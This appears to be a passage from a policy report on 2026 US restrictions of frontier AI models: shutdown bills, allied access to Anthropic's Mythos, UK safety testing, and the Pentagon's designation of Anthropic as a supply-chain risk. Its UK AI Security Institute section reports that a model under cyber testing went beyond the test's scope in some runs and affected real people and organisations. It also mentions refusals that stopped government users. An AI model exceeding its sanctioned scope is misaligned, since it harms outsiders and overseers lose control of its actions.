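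There is little evidence so far that customers are leaving because of the review. Axios reported a surge in the use of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, but linked it to customers' efforts to cut costs.

Sacks's objection is also about speed and competition, so addressing it would not necessarily help foreign customers. If officials finished every review in three days but allowed only American partners early access, they would largely resolve his complaint. A foreign security team would still have to wait for the general release.

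### What an excluded customer loses

Suppose a bank in Ohio becomes a trusted partner and a bank in Lisbon does not. Both use the same commercial payments software, and each has also written some of its own. The Ohio bank uses the new model to look for security holes.

If a flaw turns up in the shared software, the supplier can issue a patch, which also helps the Lisbon bank. But nobody uses the model to check the Lisbon bank's own software. When the developer releases the model to everyone, the Lisbon bank gets it on the same day as any attacker who can get past the model's safeguards. By then, the Ohio bank has had weeks to make repairs. An Ohio bank outside the group would have the same problem as the Lisbon bank, so the disadvantage comes from exclusion, not nationality alone. Nationality matters more if officials prefer American partners.

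Excluded customers also find it hard to plan. Levi and colleagues advise anyone waiting for a new model to prepare for delays, but a customer who doesn't know the threshold or the timetable can't tell which models are likely to be delayed. The Lisbon bank might spend money adapting its systems to an older model a week before a much better one comes out.

The Lisbon bank would probably have no legal recourse, either. When Legion LegalTech sued over the June shutdown, it could cite a written government order and a service it had been using. The bank could cite only a private White House request that OpenAI agreed to follow. US courts generally require a plaintiff to connect its harm to a particular government action, and the government would reply that OpenAI made the decision.

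### Bills that would let the government block a model

Several members of Congress want to give the government an explicit power to stop a dangerous model, with limits written into law. House members introduced two bills to do this on 23 July 2026. On 16 October, Politico published a third proposal, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What the government would need | Status |
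|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for a provisional order | Introduced in the House and sent to committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A risk of catastrophic harm, or actual harm, depending on the account | Introduced in the House |
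| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Proof to the court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked draft, which Anthropic said it would revise |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the group behind the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the power to stop a model as one part of a broader system of requirements that depend on a developer's size.

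The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a fresh finding. Consecutive orders could therefore keep a model offline for 135 days before the Secretary had to make that fresh finding.

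Each order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and appeal that court's decision. Anthropic had none of these guarantees in June, when officials disagreed among themselves about whether a repair would be enough.

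The bill might not have shortened the June shutdown, though. Fable 5 was offline for about eighteen days, well within the limit for a provisional order. The main protection would have been the higher standard. Help with a few software flaws, which Anthropic said weaker models could also find, hardly seems to amount to an imminent catastrophe, although officials might have based their case on the model's other capabilities.

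#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require leading developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

Descriptions of the bill differ on when the Secretary could act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, refers to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", while *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, from Tom's Hardware, says the power applies when a deployed model causes such harm. The sponsors' wording would let the government act before anyone was hurt, which is much closer to the concern about Mythos.

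Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, or up to $360 million if it kept a model online for eighteen days while a court considered the case. Most developers would probably obey first and sue afterwards, so a customer could lose service for weeks even if its supplier eventually won.

#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models. However, its draft bill would require the government to persuade a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would make the power easier to use, because the Commerce Secretary could act first and the developer would have to challenge the order afterwards.

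A judge's involvement before a cut-off would give foreign customers some warning and probably a public explanation, but a court might need days to understand a technical threat that could spread in hours. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and Anthropic said this part of the wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

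#### Would foreign users be treated differently?

The proposals target a model or its developer, not users of a particular nationality. A full shutdown would therefore affect American customers as much as foreign ones, which gives foreign customers some political protection because American companies would object too. Foreign customers may have less protection from the FRONTIER Act's power to "restrict" a model, since the Secretary might try to use it to limit a release to the United States.

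The bills' safeguards also mainly protect developers. According to Trahan's summary, the developer has the right to a hearing, and a foreign customer would depend on the developer to use it. A new statute would help customers much less if the Commerce Department could still get around it by sending an export-control letter. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used", which would cover such letters.

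Neither House bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science, Space and Technology Committee also due to consider it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

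## Which allies get access, and the "kill switch" dispute

In 2026 there was no public rule on which foreign organisations could be trusted partners, so friendly governments had to ask for access case by case. They mostly wanted Anthropic's Mythos models, for cyber defence. After the June order, many European politicians concluded that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI services their countries relied on.

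### Project Glasswing abroad

By April 2026, about 50 organisations were using Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more from more than 15 countries would join. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial Times* list of 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The list is incomplete and does not include Britain. *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) reported on 10 June that the telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join Project Glasswing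 publicly.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was reportedly going to get Mythos but was still negotiating terms, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. A summary in Latent Space's *Expanding Project Glasswing* cites unnamed sources who said access would also extend to NATO and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

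A foreign organisation needed to satisfy both Anthropic and the US government to get access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if it were successfully attacked. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic planned the expansion over several weeks with the US government, which reportedly approved a list of names. A Belgian water company, for example, could therefore meet all of Anthropic's conditions and still be denied access if a US official objected.

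Delays were harmful because Anthropic expected the defenders' lead to be short. It predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If so, attackers could have similar tools as early as December 2026. A hospital group that got Mythos in June would have had at least six months to find and repair its weaknesses, but one that got it in October might have had only two.

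The June order came ten days after the expansion was announced. Anthropic had just begun upgrading Glasswing partners from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, and the order barred every foreign partner from the new model, including BT, whose membership had been public for two days.

Access widened again on 21 August, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the model was available in Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. But Anthropic limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to "a set of U.S. organizations" when it launched on 1 September, which left foreign defenders who had regained Mythos 5 a version behind their American counterparts. The company said it was working with the government to admit more partners at home and abroad. Customers in the United Arab Emirates could buy the new public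 model, Fable 5.1, but not Mythos 5.1, according to the technology site tbreak.

### The summits at Evian and Ankara

G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, on 15 June, three days after the order. They discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that the other G7 members could use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

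The summit ended on 17 June with a joint statement promising closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. As B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) points out, the G7 has no formal powers, so the statement could not oblige Washington to admit anyone. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that because Europe and the United States already use each other's technology and have closely linked financial systems, both sides have an interest in citizens and companies being able to use the best models safely.

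At a closed lunch with Trump and other leaders, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis instead proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding came of it, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Some Europeans wanted limits on American power over the technology, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (ABC News, 2026). The coalition might have given allies some say in the rules, but it was less clear that it would address this concern.

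Trump showed little sympathy for them. In an interview that Axios published on 19 June, he said that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs. When the Commerce Department partly lifted its controls a week later, it readmitted no foreign organisations.

The export controls had ended by the time NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, but allies were still complaining about access. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reported that at first only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate Mythos. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said NATO had to adapt to how AI was changing the threats it faced. She argued that allies could have every capability their adversaries had, if they moved first. Stanciuc expected the subject to barely come up in the summit's official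 business and the real argument to take place in the corridors.

One reason for American caution, according to the same article, is that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. A foreign organisation with the model might find similar flaws, and so might a spy who broke into that organisation's account. Washington had a plausible reason to repair its systems before sharing the model, but this could justify only a delay, not a permanent exclusion.

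The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos when the controls ended. On 1 July, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about access through Glasswing, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. He said the Commission could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The Commission had reportedly gained access to Anthropic's latest models shortly before the order, but that access presumably either did not include Mythos or had not been restored.

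### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain had better access than most allies because of its AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023. Leading developers voluntarily let the institute test their models before release, so the government would know what the models could do and how people might misuse them.

This kind of testing requires more access than an ordinary customer has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute tested Mythos 5's hacking abilities with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, a practice it has since stopped. It reported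 the incident on 4 August. Testers with only the public Fable 5 could not have run the same test, because its safeguards would have stayed on.

#### What the White House asked

Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute before launching it on 1 September. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. The British government's public response was mild, with the Cabinet Office saying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that OpenAI was still cooperating and that the institute had tested OpenAI's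 new Astra model that same week.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

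The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Trump separately said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

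Kommersant says Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute because of the request, but Jones and Kelly had reported on 9 September, two weeks before the request became public, that the institute did not have the model. Officials may well have spoken to Anthropic earlier, since the company said at the launch that it was coordinating wider access with the government, and the official described a standing policy. Neither statement proves that officials told Anthropic to exclude the institute.

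The official's explanation also does not fully fit what happened. A rule that the US government tests first should delay British testing only until the American tests end. It could explain why the institute was able to test Astra, if American officials had already finished testing it. But Anthropic had been supplying Mythos 5.1 to American organisations since 1 September, presumably after the US government had seen it, and the institute still did not have it by late September. Britain seems to have needed permission to test Mythos 5.1, in addition to having to wait for the American tests to finish.

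#### What legal force the request had

The request had no publicly known legal force. The Office of the National Cyber Director does not issue export licences, and no report mentions a Commerce Department letter like the one in June. Executive Order 14409 makes the American reviews voluntary. The framework for them is unpublished, and Conner noted that it is unclear whether it restricts sharing models with foreign governments.

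The companies still had good reasons to comply. Sina Finance's *OpenAI、Anthropic被要求在完成白宫测试之前不能* (2026) describes their choice as turning away one of the world's best-resourced government testers or risking the White House's anger. Anthropic had more to fear than OpenAI, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reserved the right to bring back its licence requirement. Britain could not insist on access either, since developers had only ever given it to the institute voluntarily.

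#### The reversal

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its position and that American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

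Britain does not appear to have changed its position on regulation in return. Narayan was about to give a speech saying that developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards. Trump preferred to let American developers largely police themselves.

The reversal was a narrow success for Britain. It lets government testers examine new models, but does not allow a British bank or hospital to use Mythos 5.1. Like the original request, it is informal. The White House published neither decision, so it could ask the companies to stop again without revoking anything.

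### Was the June order a "kill switch"?

In the European debate, a "kill switch" means a government's power to turn off technology that another country depends on. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) treated the June order as proof that the danger was real. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis collected the French reactions and argued that the label was wrong.

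Philippe Latombe, an MP who had challenged the EU-US data-transfer agreement in court, called the order a clear case of a kill switch. He said it disproved the claim that Washington would never order a general disruption of digital services against Europe. Several likely candidates for the French presidency also spoke out:

- Jordan Bardella, of the far-right National Rally, called the suspension a reminder that AI was already a matter of national sovereignty and urged support for the French developer Mistral.
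- Bruno Retailleau, a conservative, warned that a country that depends on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight.
- Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet, as essential infrastructure that others can switch off.
- Gabriel Attal, another former prime minister, said that "the AI wars have started".
- Jean-Luc Mélenchon, of the radical left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

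The European Commission was more careful. Regnier said the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty, but that measures to achieve it should not discriminate against partners.

#### Christakis's reply

Christakis accepts that Europe is dependent and that the order may have been mistaken, disproportionate or even intended to punish Anthropic. He disputes only the claim that Washington was targeting Europe.

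Christakis cites reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, the government needed a legal tool it could use immediately. Export control was the strongest available, but it applies only to foreign persons and gives the government no obvious power to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Christakis compares this with the 1990s, when the US restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely. On his account, the order singled out foreigners because of this legal limit. He adds that officials trying to single out Europe would be unlikely to ask Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans too.

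Christakis also finds some irony in the European anger, since Europe has long argued that governments should act when a powerful AI system looks unsafe. European authorities would also have come under pressure to act if they had received a credible warning about a model's safeguards. But he does not defend the secrecy, the 90-minute deadline or the failure to consult allies. He had criticised the order for sorting people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed, so that it excluded a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal.

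The early telephone request for a full withdrawal is good evidence for Christakis's view. Americans also lost access, but this is weaker evidence because the order did not require it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept Fable 5 while Europeans lost it under the same order. The telephone request would still support Christakis's view, but the outcome would have looked much more like the kill switch that Latombe described.

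#### Two later tests of the argument

Christakis's explanation fits the order of 12 June better than it fits what the administration did afterwards.

| US action | Legal tool | Who kept or regained access | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June | Export-control letter | Nobody | All users, American and foreign |
| Lutnick's letter of 26 June | Partial lifting of the same controls | More than 100 American companies and agencies, with their foreign staff | Foreign organisations, and all users of Fable 5 |
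| White House request reported on 24 September | None made public | US government testers, who went first | Britain's AI Security Institute, until the reversal |

Lutnick's second letter showed that the department could lift the controls for named organisations, so he could presumably have added BT or a French hospital to the list as easily as an American bank. The legal tool may explain why the June order covered all foreigners, but not why only American organisations were on the list two weeks later. Officials may have started at home for practical reasons, since the systems they most wanted to protect were there, but that would still have been a choice to put Americans first.

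A purely legal explanation fits the British case even less well. The White House was not using export control, so no statute required it to distinguish between Americans and foreigners. It asked companies to put the US government ahead of a close ally, and its official gave the developers' nationality as a reason. This time American organisations had not lost access along with everyone else, because they were already using Mythos 5.1.

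However, the September request was not a kill switch in Latombe's sense either, because it did not take a working service away from any British customer. It lasted less than three weeks after it became public, and it is weak evidence of what officials intended in June. Christakis is probably right about the original order, but his argument should not reassure Europeans about future decisions, since Washington has shown that it will put Americans ahead of foreigners even without legal pressure to do so.

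Some of the disagreement is about what "kill switch" means. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says that Washington did use one. She describes AI access as "a foreign policy lever" that the US can pull alone, with immediate effect everywhere. Her point is about what the government can do, and Christakis agrees that one government's decision was enough to remove the models worldwide. But "lever" slightly overstates the case, because it suggests that Washington was trying to get something from its allies. No report says that it demanded a concession in return for lifting the June controls.

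Christakis also rejects the claim that Europe would be "better off without these models" and argues that refusing them would only weaken European defenders. This is persuasive as short-term advice but less clearly so over a longer period, because a hospital that relies on Mythos for its security would suffer more from the next order cutting off access than one that never had it.

### Offers and demands for guaranteed access

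None of the offers and demands reported between June and October 2026 requires the US government to maintain an ally's access. The G7's trusted-partner scheme was only discussed, and Anthropic said only that it intended to admit more foreign partners to Glasswing.

The EU was pursuing a more regular arrangement. In early July its delegation was in the United States working out the scope of a future technology dialogue, how often the two sides would meet and how senior the participants would be. Both sides expected to discuss frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. The dialogue could give Brussels earlier warning of a restriction, but Brussels would need a further agreement to gain a right to object. Regnier said in advance that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", so the EU did not intend to trade its technology rules for access.

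Allies have signed agreements in related areas without getting access to models in return. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure critical minerals and other parts of the AI supply chain. At the time, Washington was still denying them access to the most advanced US models. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments were concluding that they should work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

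The United Arab Emirates wanted a role in setting the restrictions. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said that trusted partners should take part in the process so that they all applied similar standards, instead of "having something that gets imposed". This would require Washington to give up some control, but the UAE would have to enforce the same limits on its own companies.

A contract with the developer would not protect an ally from a cut-off either. Anthropic could promise a foreign government ten years of access to Mythos, but it would still have to obey a US export order issued during that time. At best, the contract might entitle the customer to notice or compensation. To prevent a cut-off, an ally would need a commitment from the US government that limited the Commerce Department's power to restrict exports by letter.

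## The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic

The US government buys AI models as well as regulating them, so it can act against a developer by refusing to buy from it. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", stopped buying its models and told defence contractors to stop using them too. Anthropic could still sell to customers abroad, but the designation matters to them because an appeals court accepted an argument a foreign government could use against any American supplier.

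### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

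That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous killing and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Thayer (2026) defends that position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces unsure what they can rely on.

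On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

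### Four measures in five days

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March, he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

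Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Defense Secretary keep a supplier out of certain military information systems. According to Just Security, these are intelligence, command and control, weapons, and similarly sensitive systems. The section concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system.

Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, is broader. It lets the head of an agency act against the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the agency can refuse to contract with the supplier and bar its own contractors from using the supplier in agency work. Under either statute, officials must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures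 are not reasonably available".

| Measure | Who had to stop using or dealing with Anthropic | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post of 27 February | All federal agencies | Blocked since 26 March and ruled unlawful in August |
| Hegseth's post of 27 February | Every company doing business with the US military, even for unrelated purposes | Blocked since 26 March and ruled unlawful in August |
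| Designation under section 3252 | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | Blocked since 26 March and ruled unlawful in August |
| Designation under section 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors, in work for the Pentagon | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

### Who lost Claude

Federal agencies acted within hours of Trump's post. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that Friday, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that serves other agencies. Over the following days, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. In a memo on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems.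 The memo also required them to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defence companies.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California narrowed the restrictions with a preliminary injunction that let civilian agencies use Claude again. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts. For example, a company that writes logistics software for the Army could not use Claude on that project but could use it in its accounts department.

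Even the Pentagon did not apply the ban consistently. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos around April.

Some companies went further than they had to. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation. After the September appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider eliminating Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That might well be easier for a contractor than proving that nobody had used Claude on a Pentagon project.

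### What could follow for customers abroad

The damage Lin described fell on federal agencies, their contractors and Anthropic. The possible effects abroad are mostly inferred from the wording of the orders. Hegseth's post was the most broadly worded, because a "partner" of the US military could be a foreign company or even another country's armed forces.

The remaining ban is most likely to affect foreign defence contractors. Under Hegseth's post, a British company that makes navigation equipment for the US Navy would have had to stop all business with Anthropic, so it could not have used Claude even for payroll. Under section 4713, it can use Claude for payroll but not for the Navy contract. This restriction seems to depend on who the work is for, so being British would not exempt the company.

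Allied forces could lose Claude on systems they share with the Americans. Dutch officers who log into a Pentagon planning tool, for example, would lose any feature that runs on Claude once the Pentagon removes the model. The ban does not apply to the Dutch defence ministry's own networks. The ministry might drop Claude there too, to avoid problems when connecting to American systems, but that is conjecture. The same administration approved many overseas organisations for Mythos Preview that spring, which is some evidence against a wider effect on allies.

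The ban could have reached many more people through the cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude abroad and do business with the US military. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have made each of them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and any that chose the Pentagon would have had to stop selling Claude, even to customers abroad. Lin blocked the post within a month, and Amazon was still selling Anthropic's newest models in June.

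A lasting ban could also hurt foreign customers by weakening their supplier. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. With less money, it might develop new models more slowly, which would affect domestic and foreign customers alike.

### The California ruling

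On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same measures anyway.

Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the Pentagon's four-page risk memo. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin reasoned that officials would hardly have kept negotiating with a company they expected to sabotage its own product.

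She also found that the Pentagon had violated section 3252 and denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. That section did not let Hegseth order every defence contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers, and stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a 2–1 decision. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the argument, which rests largely on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. Officials acted against the company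 only when negotiations broke down.

The two judges also found the procedure fair. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, but an agency can delay the notice for an urgent national security reason. They thought Anthropic received prompt notice of the exclusion and then a proper opportunity to contest it.

Much of the case concerned the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the law was about hostile states and other bad actors. The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that a supplier can therefore be a risk because of what it does, whatever its reasons. Anthropic fits these definitions because it controls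 how Claude behaves, and Claude declines some tasks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon found unreasonable. Her objection has force, because a mapping company whose software shuts out users beyond the number the Army has paid for also "controls" its product in order to "deny" its use. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but judges tend to defer to such findings.

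The rulings differ on the government's motive, but they concerned different measures. Lin also had to judge Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, while the appeals judges reviewed only the narrower exclusion under section 4713. The majority's timeline reasonably explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it is a much weaker explanation of why Hegseth wanted even a contractor's payroll office to stop using it.

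On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

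### Is a supplier's control over its model a security risk?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the evidence did not support this. Anthropic gave the Pentagon a fixed copy of the model, and Lin found it undisputed that the company could not alter that copy, shut it down or see what users typed. Any change would have required a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would have tested before use.

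The appeals majority relied on the narrower point that Anthropic shapes the model before delivering it. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the D.C. Circuit noted that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The government's lawyers often cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

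The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Lin gave the dispute much less weight because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Testing reduces the risk of an unexpected refusal but cannot eliminate it, because nobody can try every prompt. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

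A foreign government could make a stronger version of this argument. Suppose the Danish navy plans supply routes with an American model that it uses over the internet. Because the navy has no fixed copy, the developer can replace the model or add a filter overnight, as Anthropic did when Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier. The US government could also order the developer to withdraw the model, which was not a danger the Pentagon faced. On the majority's reasoning, their ability to stop the navy from using the model would be enough to support Denmark's argument, even if Denmark thought neither was hostile.

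However, the argument applies to non-American companies too. The Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and a French developer also decides what its models refuse. The Danish navy would therefore have good reason to want a fixed copy that it could test, whoever made it. Its reason to avoid American suppliers in particular would be Washington's power over them. Denmark would also need its own legal grounds to exclude a supplier, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, thinks the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe.

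### A ban on buying and a ban on selling

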